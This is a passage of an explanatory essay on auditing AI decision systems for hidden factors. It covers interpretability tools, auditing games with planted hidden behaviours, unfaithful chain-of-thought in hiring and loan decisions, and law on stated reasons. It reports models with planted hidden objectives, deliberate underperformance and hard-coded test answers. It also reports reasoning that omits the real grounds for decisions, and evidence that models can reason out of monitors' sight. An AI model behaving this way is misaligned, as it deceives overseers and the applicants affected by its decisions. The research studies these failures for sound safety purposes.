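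Measurements at each layer can also show where a factor starts to affect the decision. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, compared a language model before and after training it to follow instructions and human preferences. In early layers, this training hardly changed the effect of race, gender or disability on hiring decisions. By the last layer, it had shifted decisions in favour of Black and female candidates (by 0.440 and 0.267 on their scale) and slightly against disabled ones (−0.083).

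### Sparse autoencoders and the profession classifier

Probes, erasure and swapping all require the auditor to name nervousness first. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum:

a = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + c + ε

Each v is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in the current case. The constant c is the same for every case, and ε is the error left over from the sum. Training penalises the size of ε and the total strength of the features, so only a few features are active at once. People name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. The autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained had 64 times as many features as the layer had activations, and left 1% to 15% of the variation unexplained.

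Their experiment, published in March 2024, is the closest to the roadside problem. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

They estimated each feature's effect on the classifier's accuracy and found 67 that mattered. A person examined each one and judged 55 of them irrelevant to the task, such as features that promote female-associated language. The researchers then set those 55 to zero. They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

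| Classifier | Correct profession | Prediction matches gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then more training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 single neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about 50% of the time. The fall from 87.4% to 54.0% is good evidence that the original classifier relied on gender, because removing the features changed its predictions and made them more accurate on the real task. The reliance did not return after extra training on the same one-sided data. A person could interpret almost none of the individual neurons, and so could not judge which ones to remove. Even when the researchers used the balanced data to choose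 55 neurons, removing them worked much less well than removing features.

However, the conditions were favourable because the language model was small and there were only two professions. The researchers had chosen gender as the unwanted signal, so they knew what a suspicious feature might look like. On the roadside, a person would have to judge more ambiguous features, such as one that is active during long pauses before an answer.

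*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the test with autoencoders specialised for the subject and improved profession accuracy by 1.7%. Lee and colleagues are more sceptical. They point out that a feature for refusing requests, which researchers had identified in chat conversations, failed to carry over to ordinary web text. They argue that a feature linking gender and profession might likewise have a different role in data where the two are unrelated.

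Samuel Marks returned to the problem with larger models in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), using erasure instead of autoencoders. The study used language models to select job applicants for interview from CVs that differed only in signs of race or gender. When the instructions included details about the company, one model, Mistral Small 24B, selected Black applicants 11 percentage points more often than white ones. The researchers took the difference between the average activations for each pair of groups in a separate, artificial dataset, and shifted every applicant's activations along it to the midpoint between the groups. In the four models they edited, the gaps fell below 1 percentage point in most cases and below 2.5 in all cases.

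The edit also worked when the applicant's college was the only clue to race. A college might also signal prestige or region, but the models were probably using race, because the directions came from other data in which race was stated or implied by names.

A model that answers at random also shows no racial gap, so Karvonen and Marks checked that the edited models still worked. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Setting the directions to zero instead of the midpoint severely impaired the Gemma-3 models. An auditor who checked only whether the gap disappeared could have mistaken that damage for evidence that the models relied on race.

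### Tests with planted behaviours

To test whether such tools help in practice, researchers run auditing games, in which they train a hidden behaviour into a model and ask people who do not know what it is to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 game, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. In another game that year, auditors who could only query the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming. Four teams are too few to rank tools, and a team that has learned the answer cannot play the same game again.

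Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any was right. They ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

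| Agent's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat, plus continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus forcing the first words of a reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus any of these three techniques without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
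| Chat, plus activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

The tools that used activations did worse than the best prompting tools. The strongest activation tools were activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and a method that changes a model's activations to push it towards confessing. Each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall.

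Results also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. When they planted a behaviour with documents describing it and used the milder training against confession, the five activation tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training against confession, the same tools lowered it by 3 to 4 points.

One planted behaviour, which resembles reliance on a disfavoured factor, was that the model gave only positive feedback to users who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. No activation tool helped to find it. Having the model write users' messages, with a helper, exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. None of the three best techniques would work on the roadside network, because it writes no text.

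A tool can also produce a useful clue that the agent fails to interpret. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general coding questions.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied behaviours that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, runs a language model on real users' prompts and picks out unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then makes various edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated a function's range in 26 of 30 replies when the parameters were named "max" and "min", but in 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

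They turned these experiments into a test. A second AI agent, the predictor, reads the original conversation and a description of an edit, and estimates the chance that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. In some runs it could also consult an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. The table gives the AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B:

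| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 as predictor | GPT-5.5 as predictor | Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 81.4% | 81.9% | 79.3% |
| Also an activation oracle | 81.0% | 81.0% | 78.4% |
| Also a natural-language autoencoder | 80.8% | 81.2% | 65.4% |
| Also a sparse autoencoder | 81.2% | 80.9% | 74.6% |

No tool improved any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Changing the number of queries or improving the instructions did not help.

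The researchers looked most closely at the natural-language autoencoder. Its descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. The researchers examined 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour. Only three of these claims (0.6%) had any description, among those the predictor consulted, which stated that the feature caused the behaviour. Among individual descriptions, the share was 0.02%.

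Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to find because narrow training often leaves something in the activations that has no source in the conversation. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, for example, an auditor can look for a concept that nobody has mentioned. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary part of the input. A driver's nervousness is already in the roadside recording, so a tool that describes activations might well report it whether or not the network relies on it.

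The two tests also involve different tasks. An AuditBench agent has to discover an unknown behaviour, and can follow up any clue by chatting with the model. CHIVE's predictor already knows the behaviour and the suspected cause, and has to judge whether they are connected without running anything. CHIVE excluded tools that change activations, because using one could come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to forecast. Its negative result therefore does not apply to erasure or swapping.

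### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also used the experiments as training data. They showed a model one of its own conversations, asked whether a given edit would change its behaviour, and trained it to answer yes or no correctly. They used about 37,000 examples for Qwen3-8B and about 40,000 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B.

The training carried over to a different task, in which a user described a moral dispute from Reddit and added an opinion about who was at fault. The model was asked whether its verdict would change without the opinion. Before training, the smaller model always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it had not. The larger model still answered yes too rarely, in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered. On new CHIVE claims, both models did about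 as well as Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation.

When trained on the data about Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and Qwen likewise predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did. These results give no sign that a model has special access to its own workings. A separate model might therefore learn to predict how edits would affect the roadside network's flags, even though that network cannot answer questions. But this would take thousands of tested edits, and an auditor who could make that many good edits could count how often the decision flips instead.

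## When the model writes its own reasons

The roadside network produces only a score, so its operators have to supply the reasons for each flag. A language model can produce both a decision and reasons for it. A bank can give the model a loan application, ask it to reason step by step before approving or rejecting the loan, and keep the text as the rationale. That rationale may not record how the model decided, even though the same model wrote it.

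### Why the text is not a record

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each by running all the text so far, including the application and its own earlier writing, through its layers. The reasoning it writes before the decision, known as its chain of thought, can therefore affect the decision, but reasons it writes afterwards cannot.

Even a chain of thought that affects the decision can omit a factor. The model computes many thousands of activations for each token and does not have to put any of them into words. A factor can change the decision directly, or it can change what the model writes about something else. Suppose a model describes an applicant's debts favourably in 60% of its runs if the application mentions one religion, and in 50% if it mentions another. Suppose also that it approves 90% of applicants after a favourable description and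 10% after an unfavourable one. The approval rates are then:

first religion: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%

second religion: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%

The whole 8-point gap passes through the written reasoning, although the texts need not mention religion. Someone reading them one by one would find a sensible argument about debt in each.

An auditor should therefore treat the reasoning as another output to test. If changing the sentence about religion changes the decision, but neither version's reasoning mentions religion, the reasoning is incomplete, and researchers call it unfaithful.

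In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the correct answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often and wrote arguments for it that did not mention the pattern.

### Job applicants and realistic instructions

In the hiring study where they erased race and gender from models' activations, Karvonen and Marks also examined what the models wrote about the applicants. Every set of instructions included one of four warnings against bias. When the instructions were short and simple, the warnings kept the gaps between groups close to zero.

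The gaps appeared when the researchers made the instructions more realistic, either by adding a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The gaps remained about the same size when the researchers deleted the diversity language from Meta's description, which suggests that this language did not cause them.

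Small changes in the instructions had unpredictable effects. When GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer only yes or no, Meta's description produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for reasoning first removed the gaps, but adding the top-10% rule brought them back. A model can therefore pass a paired test with simplified instructions but fail in use, so an auditor should run the test with the operators' own instructions.

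In the conditions where the commercial models showed significant gaps, Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. Neither method found any justification that mentioned race or gender.

These models had been instructed to explain themselves. Earlier work by Chua and Evans suggested that the reasoning of models trained to reason at length before answering might more often mention what influenced their answers. Karvonen and Marks therefore tested Claude 4 Sonnet with its trained reasoning, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. The decision flipped for 63 CVs, and the reasoning never acknowledged race or gender in these cases. If it acknowledged them in 5% of such cases on average, the chance of finding no acknowledgement in 63 cases would be only about 4%.

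Whether a model's written reasons are faithful may depend on the task. A model may need to write out the steps of a hard problem to solve it, and the text is then more likely to reflect how it reached the answer. Screening a CV takes few steps, and almost any CV offers material for a plausible argument for or against the candidate.

Their internal edit reduced the gaps without relying on the text, even in a test that combined General Motors' description with the top-10% rule. In settings where the models had shown no bias, it changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. This is good evidence that representations of race and gender drove the decisions. The researchers edited open models but checked the written reasoning of commercial ones, so although the two results together make a strong case, no single model provided both.

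### Searching for factors that the reasoning omits

Karvonen and Marks chose race and gender in advance. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for omitted factors. For each application x and factor c, they make a version x⁺ that adds or strengthens the factor and a version x⁻ that removes it. M(x) is 1 if the model accepts the applicant and 0 if not. The factor is an "unverbalized bias" if it meets two conditions:

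- **Influence.** The pairs with M(x⁺) = 1 and M(x⁻) = 0 outnumber the pairs with the opposite result, or the reverse, by more than chance would explain according to McNemar's test.
- **Omission.** The model's reasoning cites the factor as a justification in at most 30% of the pairs in which the decision flipped.

Repeating a fact from the application does not count as citing it. Paraphrasing the factor does, and so does dismissing it as irrelevant.

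"Bias" here means a systematic shift in decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues leave it to the user to judge whether the shift is unfair. For example, an applicant's command of English might be a legitimate consideration for a particular job but not for a loan.

The search works as follows:

1. A program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar cases and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications, but not the tested model's answers, and proposes factors that might matter. For each factor it writes instructions for adding it, removing it and recognising it in the reasoning.
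2. Another language model creates pairs of applications, and a third rejects factors whose edits change something else as well. This check removed 42% of the candidates.
3. The tested model decides the original applications. The program drops any factor that the reasoning cites in more than 30% of its responses.
4. The tested model decides the edited pairs, starting with 20 applications from each group and doubling the number at each stage. The program drops a factor if the reasoning cites it too often in flipped pairs, or if it has almost no chance of reaching significance. It stops early if the evidence is already strong.

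The significance threshold is 0.05 divided by the number of factors tested, which is typically 30 to 190. Stopping early took about a third less computation than testing every factor on every application.

### The loan applicant's religion

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). The models acted as a recruiter, a loan officer and a university admissions officer.

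In one loan case, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application and approved another that was identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model did not cite religion in its written reasoning for either decision. It discussed the same debt-to-income ratio both times, but treated it as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval.

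In the loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. A result this strong would occur by chance less than once in a million tries. The model's reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped cases, well below the 30% limit. For the other six models, the search dropped religion because their reasoning cited it too often. Those models may still rely on religion, since dismissing it as irrelevant also counts as citing it.

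The same thing could happen if police gave a language model a written report of a traffic stop. Adding "his hands shook" to the report might lead the model to call a late rental return implausible rather than a change of plans. The rationale would cite only travel plans, which the courts accept, and its facts would be correct. To check for this, an auditor could compare rationales written with and without that sentence in the report. The auditor would hide the sentence and the final decisions, then ask people to rate how suspicious each rationale makes the trip sound. A consistent difference between the two versions would show that nervousness had affected the account of the trip.

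### Results across the three tasks

The table counts the models in which each kind of factor met both conditions, and gives the sizes of the effects in percentage points.

| Task | Applications | Gender | Race or ethnicity | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 models, 2.8 to 5.1 | 5 models, 2.7 to 5.1 | Spanish (1 model, 4.0) |
| Loans | 2,500 | 5 models, 1.5 to 2.8 | 2 models, 2.0 to 6.0 | English proficiency (3 models, 2.1 to 4.8), formal tone (2 models, 3.3 to 4.4), religion (1 model, 3.7) |
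| Admissions | 1,500 | 3 models, 2.6 to 6.0 | 4 models, 2.6 to 5.8 | None |

Every gender effect favoured women, and every race or ethnicity effect favoured the minority group. The hiring task used a single software engineering job, so it cannot show whether the models would also favour women for jobs such as nursing. Many of the 52 results overlap. For example, gender in hiring appears in six versions, some of which changed the pronouns and others the first name.

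The effects averaged 3.4 points, or about 34 decisions in every 1,000. Arcuschin and colleagues call such figures lower bounds because their strict thresholds suppress borderline results. This is a reason to expect that the search missed other effects, but it doesn't make the reported estimates too low. Some of the estimates may be too high, because a small effect is more likely to pass a strict test when chance has exaggerated it.

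Of the 52 confidence intervals, 17 (33%) include zero, which seems to conflict with the strict tests that all of these effects passed. The conflict probably arises because the intervals come from the Agresti–Caffo method, which treats the paired decisions as independent samples. In the invented test of 1,000 edited recordings, where the system flagged 40% of nervous versions and 36% of calm ones, the paired interval ran from about 2 to 6 points. Ignoring the pairing would widen it to between −0.3 and 8.3 points. The intervals that include zero are therefore weak evidence against those effects, although they show how imprecisely the study measured the effects' sizes.

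### Flips that chance causes

The omission condition also has a weakness. The models generated their words partly at random and judged each version of an application only once, so some decisions would have flipped even if the two versions had been identical. When chance caused the flip, it was correct to leave religion out of the explanation.

Suppose 200 decisions flip, 120 in one direction and 80 in the other. If chance pushes equally in both directions, it could account for 160 of them, leaving 40 that the factor caused. Even if the model cited the factor in all 40, the citation rate would be only 20% of the 200. The search would report the factor as omitted although the model had cited it whenever it changed a decision. An auditor can estimate how many flips are due to chance by running identical applications twice.

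In the loan task's largest effect, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 6.0 percentage points more often when the application gave a minority ethnicity. The reported significance implies that the decision flipped in about 150 of the 1,490 pairs, roughly 120 in favour of the minority version and 30 against. If noise flips pairs equally in both directions, it could explain at most about 60 of these flips, so ethnicity caused at least about 90. The model cited ethnicity in its reasoning in only 1.7% of the flipped pairs, or two or three of them.

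In one of these pairs, the applicant was a 55-year-old janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the application listed him as Caucasian, the model wrote that the income was suspicious for a janitor, cited "potential fraud or misrepresentation" and rejected him. When the application listed him as African American, the model described the same income as "a strong income level" and approved the loan. A reviewer who saw only the rejection might well have agreed with it, since the income is odd for a janitor.

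### How far to trust the search

To test whether the search could find a hidden factor, Arcuschin and colleagues planted preferences in Gemma 3 27B through its instructions. They told the model to keep the preference out of its reasoning in 40 tests and to state it in another 40. The search found 34 of the 40 secret preferences, identified the direction of each correctly, and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because the detector wrongly flagged ordinary financial terms as mentions of the factor. A preference planted by explicit instruction may be much stronger than a natural effect of three points, so the search could miss a larger share of natural preferences.

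The detector also made mistakes on ordinary responses, where it agreed with human judgements on 84 of 100 samples. Its errors were mostly claims that the reasoning cited a factor when people thought it had not, so it missed omissions more often than it reported false ones. In five repeated searches on one model's loan decisions, gender appeared every time and English proficiency four times.

Some edits also changed more than the intended factor. In one pair of applications meant to differ in tone, the casual applicant wanted money to "take a nice vacation, just relax and have some great times", whereas the formal applicant called the vacation much needed. Gemma 3 27B rejected the casual version and wrote that the vacation was a sign of poor priorities. It may have responded to the difference in stated need as well as to the tone.

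The results for Grok 4.1 Fast show why an auditor should report influence and omission separately. The model had no omitted factors in the admissions task, mainly because its reasoning mentioned most demographic factors. It mentioned one factor related to race in 67.5% of its original responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions, it sometimes presented an applicant's background as a point in their favour because it "adds diversity value". An applicant who objects to the use of race gains little when the model discloses it, but an auditor can then find the problem by reading the model's reasoning.

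Training a model to reason did not clearly make it more open about its reasons. On loans, the search excluded 97.0% of factors for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and 97.2% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a counterpart without that training, because the models' reasoning cited them. It found the same number of omitted factors for both.

Asking a model which change would have altered its decision is not a reliable substitute for making the change. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mayne and others, in which language models often proposed edits that were larger than necessary or too small to change the decision. The CHIVE experiments showed that models can learn to predict the effects of edits better, but this training depends on edits whose effects have already been tested.

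### How much reasoning is visible at the end of 2026

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why some of a model's reasoning on a sufficiently long problem must pass through the text it writes. In a Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models, each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps the model can take before it writes something. For a longer chain of steps, the model has to store intermediate results in the text.

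A decision about an applicant does not require this. In Karvonen and Marks's yes-or-no tests, the models decided without writing any reasons at all.

Models can now also solve much harder problems without writing down their reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this in its tests of models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models in the tests could solve this way would take about 6 minutes.

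*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) found that the length of tasks models can complete without a chain of thought has doubled roughly every year. An increase from 6 minutes to 40 is about 2.7 doublings, so GPT-6 Astra may be well ahead of that trend, although the two studies may have measured difficulty differently.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces the ability to reason without writing out the steps partly to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Models that predict text better are also better at this kind of reasoning, and some changes to a network's architecture improve it too. The researchers expect the chain of thought to become less useful for oversight as models become more intelligent, though they call their measures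 imperfect.

Newer models can also control more of what their reasoning contains. When AISI told models to leave out particular content, recent ones did so more successfully than earlier ones, but they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The reasoning behind a loan decision is usually far shorter, so its length would offer little protection against such omissions. AISI's tests used explicit instructions, and it gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

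## What the law asks of a stated reason

Suppose a police force, an employer and a bank each use a network to score recorded conversations, from traffic stops, job interviews and loan interviews respectively. Each network counts nervousness against people, but none of the organisations mentions nervousness in its stated rationale. The omission has different legal consequences for each organisation because each is subject to a different legal test.

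| Rule | What it asks | Effect of the hidden reliance on nervousness |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment, if police justify the stop with other facts | Would those facts make a reasonable officer suspicious? | Usually none |
| Fourth Amendment, if police offer the flag as evidence | How much does the flag add to the other facts? | Can be decisive |
| Discrimination law | Was a protected trait, such as race, a ground for the decision? | Indirect: a false reason can suggest that the employer is hiding a forbidden one |
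| US credit rules | Are the stated reasons the ones the lender used? | A breach in itself, if nervousness was a principal reason |

### The officer's motive

In *Whren v. United States* (1996), plainclothes officers looking for drugs in Washington stopped a truck after its driver waited too long at a junction and turned without signalling. They found drugs in the truck. The Supreme Court held that the officers' motive was irrelevant because the traffic violations gave them probable cause. *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data* (Berman, 2020) explains that an officer need not personally believe that the suspect is guilty, so long as a reasonable person could. Purpose matters for some searches that need no individual suspicion, such as those at checkpoints. The Court also said that a driver who suspects racial targeting should rely on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection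 instead.

Suppose a trooper knows as much about a driver's trip as Trooper Burgett did in *Jordan*. The network flags the driver because of a shaky voice, and the trooper calls for a dog. In court, the prosecution cites the travel plans and never mentions the flag. Under the logic of *Whren*, the network's reliance on nervousness matters no more than the trooper's private hunch would. Judge Thapar took a similar view in *Jordan*, and Judge Gilman rejected it.

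Timing limits this excuse because courts consider what the police knew before they seized someone, as Keene notes in *(Mis)Judging Suspicion* (2026). If the flag prompts the trooper to prolong the stop before asking about the trip, the answers come too late to justify the delay. The network may already have received the rental details, but a court would have to decide whether a fact in a computer's input counts as something the police knew.

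Under an objective test, a court can also rely on a rationale that nobody held at the time. Keene describes *United States v. Flowers* (2021), in which an officer watched two men sit in a parked car outside an open convenience store for ten to fifteen seconds before police cars blocked them in. The appeals court called the men "dawdling" and wrote that they had parked as far as possible from the shopfront, as if to rob the store or its customers. The officer had not testified that the parking space was suspicious, and according to the dissent, the small car park had only five or six free spaces. Because the judges supplied this reason for suspicion, even a perfect audit of the officer's reasons would not have tested the reasons that decided the case.

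### The flag as evidence

But if the trooper testifies that the driver was nervous and that the system flagged the car, the prosecution is offering the flag as a second ground for suspicion. The flag's value depends on what the network detected.

Among the nervous drivers in the first invented example, a flag based on the speech cue S leaves the chance of drugs at 18.2%, whereas a flag based on the trip cue T raises it to 27.5%. A judge could not see this difference from the two systems' performance figures, which are identical. Treating the S system's flag as further evidence would count the driver's nervousness twice, giving a weak factor more weight than the courts allow.

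The hidden reliance is therefore relevant even under an objective test when the police use the output as evidence, and it matters most when they have no other evidence.

### The Contraband Detector

Brennan-Marquez (2017), in *Plausible Cause*, imagines such a case. Police use a tool called the Contraband Detector to find homes that contain illegal weapons. It draws on more than a hundred inputs, and 80% of the homes it picks contain illegal weapons. It displays only an address, and the officers do not know which inputs mattered. They ask a judge for a warrant to search 285 Court St., Apt. 2L, and cite only the tool's success rate.

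Brennan-Marquez argues that the judge should refuse. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Probable cause requires a plausible account of wrongdoing, and a high probability does not supply one.
2. An account is plausible if it explains the known facts well compared with the best innocent explanation.
3. To compare explanations, a judge needs inputs that are known, that can be traced to the output, and that are rich enough to suggest more than one explanation.
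4. The Contraband Detector's inputs are neither known to the officers nor traceable, so the judge cannot make the comparison.
5. The success rate alone therefore cannot justify the search.

Two examples support the first step. A lanky teenager with heart palpitations reads about Marfan's syndrome, which affects two or three people in 10,000. He probably does not have it, but it would explain both his build and his symptoms, so he has good reason to call a doctor. Conversely, suppose 80% of homes using ten times the average amount of electricity have turned out to contain drug laboratories. Drugs are then the probable explanation for any such home, but a judge cannot tell from the meter reading whether it contains a laboratory, a keen cook or someone running a computer server.

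Brennan-Marquez finds the same reasoning in the Supreme Court's decisions. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police with a warrant to search a tavern for heroin also searched its customers and found heroin on one of them. The Court held that searching him was unlawful because the police knew nothing about him except that he was there. Brennan-Marquez thinks a study showing that 51% of the tavern's weekday customers were involved with drugs would not have changed the result. That may be right, but the Court had no such study, so the case does not establish that statistics could never be enough.

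The argument is stronger on why explanations are worth having even when a machine predicts well without them. They serve purposes that a success rate does not. A judge should be able to object to a tool's use of race or religion, even though it might improve the predictions. An explanation also lets the suspect's side of the story compete with the police's, and officers who expect to explain a search may choose their targets more carefully.

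Brennan-Marquez accepts that a machine's output, if intelligible, can be one fact among several, like a drug dog's alert. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court told judges to assess a dog's alert in light of all the circumstances, and a lower court later rejected an alert partly because of sweltering heat. An officer on the scene can notice such things, whereas the Contraband Detector makes its prediction away from any scene. The roadside system falls in between. The trooper is standing beside the car and could ask about sleep if the system reported that a long pause had triggered the flag, but doesn't know what to check if it reports only "search".

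### Selbst's reply

Selbst (2017), in *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords*, accepts that probable cause involves more than probability but considers the Contraband Detector unrealistic. People can test a black box by changing its inputs and watching the output, and can ask its engineers where the training data came from. Selbst also finds the hypothetical inconsistent, because the tool uses over a hundred inputs and yet ignores context. If the tool distinguishes flats from houses, entering the address as a flat will change the estimate. A model with enough relevant inputs already weighs innocent explanations against guilty ones in this way.

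Selbst also disputes Brennan-Marquez's reading of *United States v. Sokolow* (1989) as a case about plausible explanations. Drug agents had stopped a traveller at Honolulu airport for six reasons. He had paid $2,100 in cash for his tickets, flown to Miami, stayed only 48 hours, checked no luggage, used a name that did not match his phone listing and appeared nervous. The Court approved the stop without asking the agents why those factors indicate drug trafficking. To Selbst, this looks much like what a statistical model does. A human judge is still useful for noticing a fact that the model lacks, such as that it was Super Bowl weekend in Miami. But if the model already has that fact, a judge who adjusts for it counts it twice.

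Selbst argues in reply that an explanation must answer a particular legal question. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller said that a young man at a bus stop had a gun. The Court wanted evidence that the tip was reliable, but did not require an account of who the caller was and how the caller knew. By analogy, a court worried about reliability should ask for the model's track record, and a court worried about discrimination should ask whether the output changes when only the protected trait changes. Selbst sees no Fourth Amendment question that requires explaining the whole model.

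For the roadside system, the relevant question is how far the flag depends on nervousness, which an auditor could answer with paired recordings without explaining how the network handles everything else. But the reply makes this testing sound easier than it is for video. It mainly discusses variables that someone can alter separately, and video has no separate variable for nervousness. Selbst concedes in a footnote that even named variables depend on one another, which complicates the test. The claim that a model accounts for innocent explanations also holds only for explanations that its inputs and training cases can reveal. A network that has no data on how long a driver has been awake may not be able to distinguish fear from fatigue.

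### Berman's position

Berman imagines a case closer to the roadside system. An officer stops a car for rolling through a stoplight, and a model that is "80 percent accurate" predicts that the car is carrying drugs. The officer searches the boot and finds them. Berman argues that such a search requires accuracy, but that no level of accuracy is sufficient.

For the Contraband Detector, 80% is the share of selected homes that contain weapons, whereas accuracy usually also covers the cases that a model does not select. If one car in ten carries drugs and a model correctly classifies 80% of the carriers and 80% of the others, it flags 800 cars with drugs and 1,800 without in every 10,000, so fewer than a third of the flagged cars contain drugs. Berman's argument would apply even if 80% of the flagged cars did.

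Berman argues that individual suspicion also protects dignity, autonomy and fair procedure. A person facing a search should be able to ask why the police chose them rather than someone else, and to dispute the answer. If the police say only that the model is right nine times in ten, an innocent person learns only that they must be one of the errors. They also cannot show that the correlation the model used does not apply to them if they do not know what it is.

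The choice of model makes this worse. Berman cites a comparison of 500,000 credit files in which the scores from three credit bureaus differed by at least 50 points for 29% of consumers. The systems that flag on S and on T are a more extreme case, since they disagree about 45% of drivers. For many of those drivers, the true reason for being flagged would be that the police had bought one system rather than the other.

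Berman does not think it is enough to leave the final decision to a trooper or judge, because people tend to defer to a computer's output and cannot explain it either. Radar guns and drug dogs are also opaque, but they are used for factual questions, such as whether a car was speeding. The roadside system combines many facts into a judgement about suspicion, which is closer to the judge's task.

Berman acknowledges that all evidence is probabilistic to some degree, which is a difficulty for this position. A trooper who finds a late rental return suspicious is also generalising from other drivers. The difference is that the driver can answer the trooper with an email extending the rental. The argument seems to depend mostly on this ability to contest a particular ground, and an accurate account of what the system relied on would restore part of that ability. A false account might be worse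 than none, since a driver who disproved the travel-plan theory would still be flagged for a shaky voice.

Courts are free to reject these scholars' arguments, but all three would object to a flag whose basis nobody had examined. Selbst would object because someone could have tested it, and the other two because the driver could not respond to it.

### Discrimination law and the actual ground

In discrimination law, whether a decision is lawful usually depends on the actual reasons for it. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or race. The characteristic need not be the only reason, as long as it significantly influenced the decision, even if the decision-maker was unaware of that influence. An employer therefore cannot avoid liability by showing that lawful reasons would have been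 enough, although the police can under *Whren*.

The law can also treat a criterion as equivalent to a protected characteristic that the criterion does not mention. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a swimming pool gave free admission to people of pensionable age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. When a husband and wife who were both 61 visited, only the husband had to pay. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, although the council only wanted to help pensioners, because the law defined pensionable age by sex. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in *Dekker* (1990), in which an employer had refused to hire a woman because she was pregnant.

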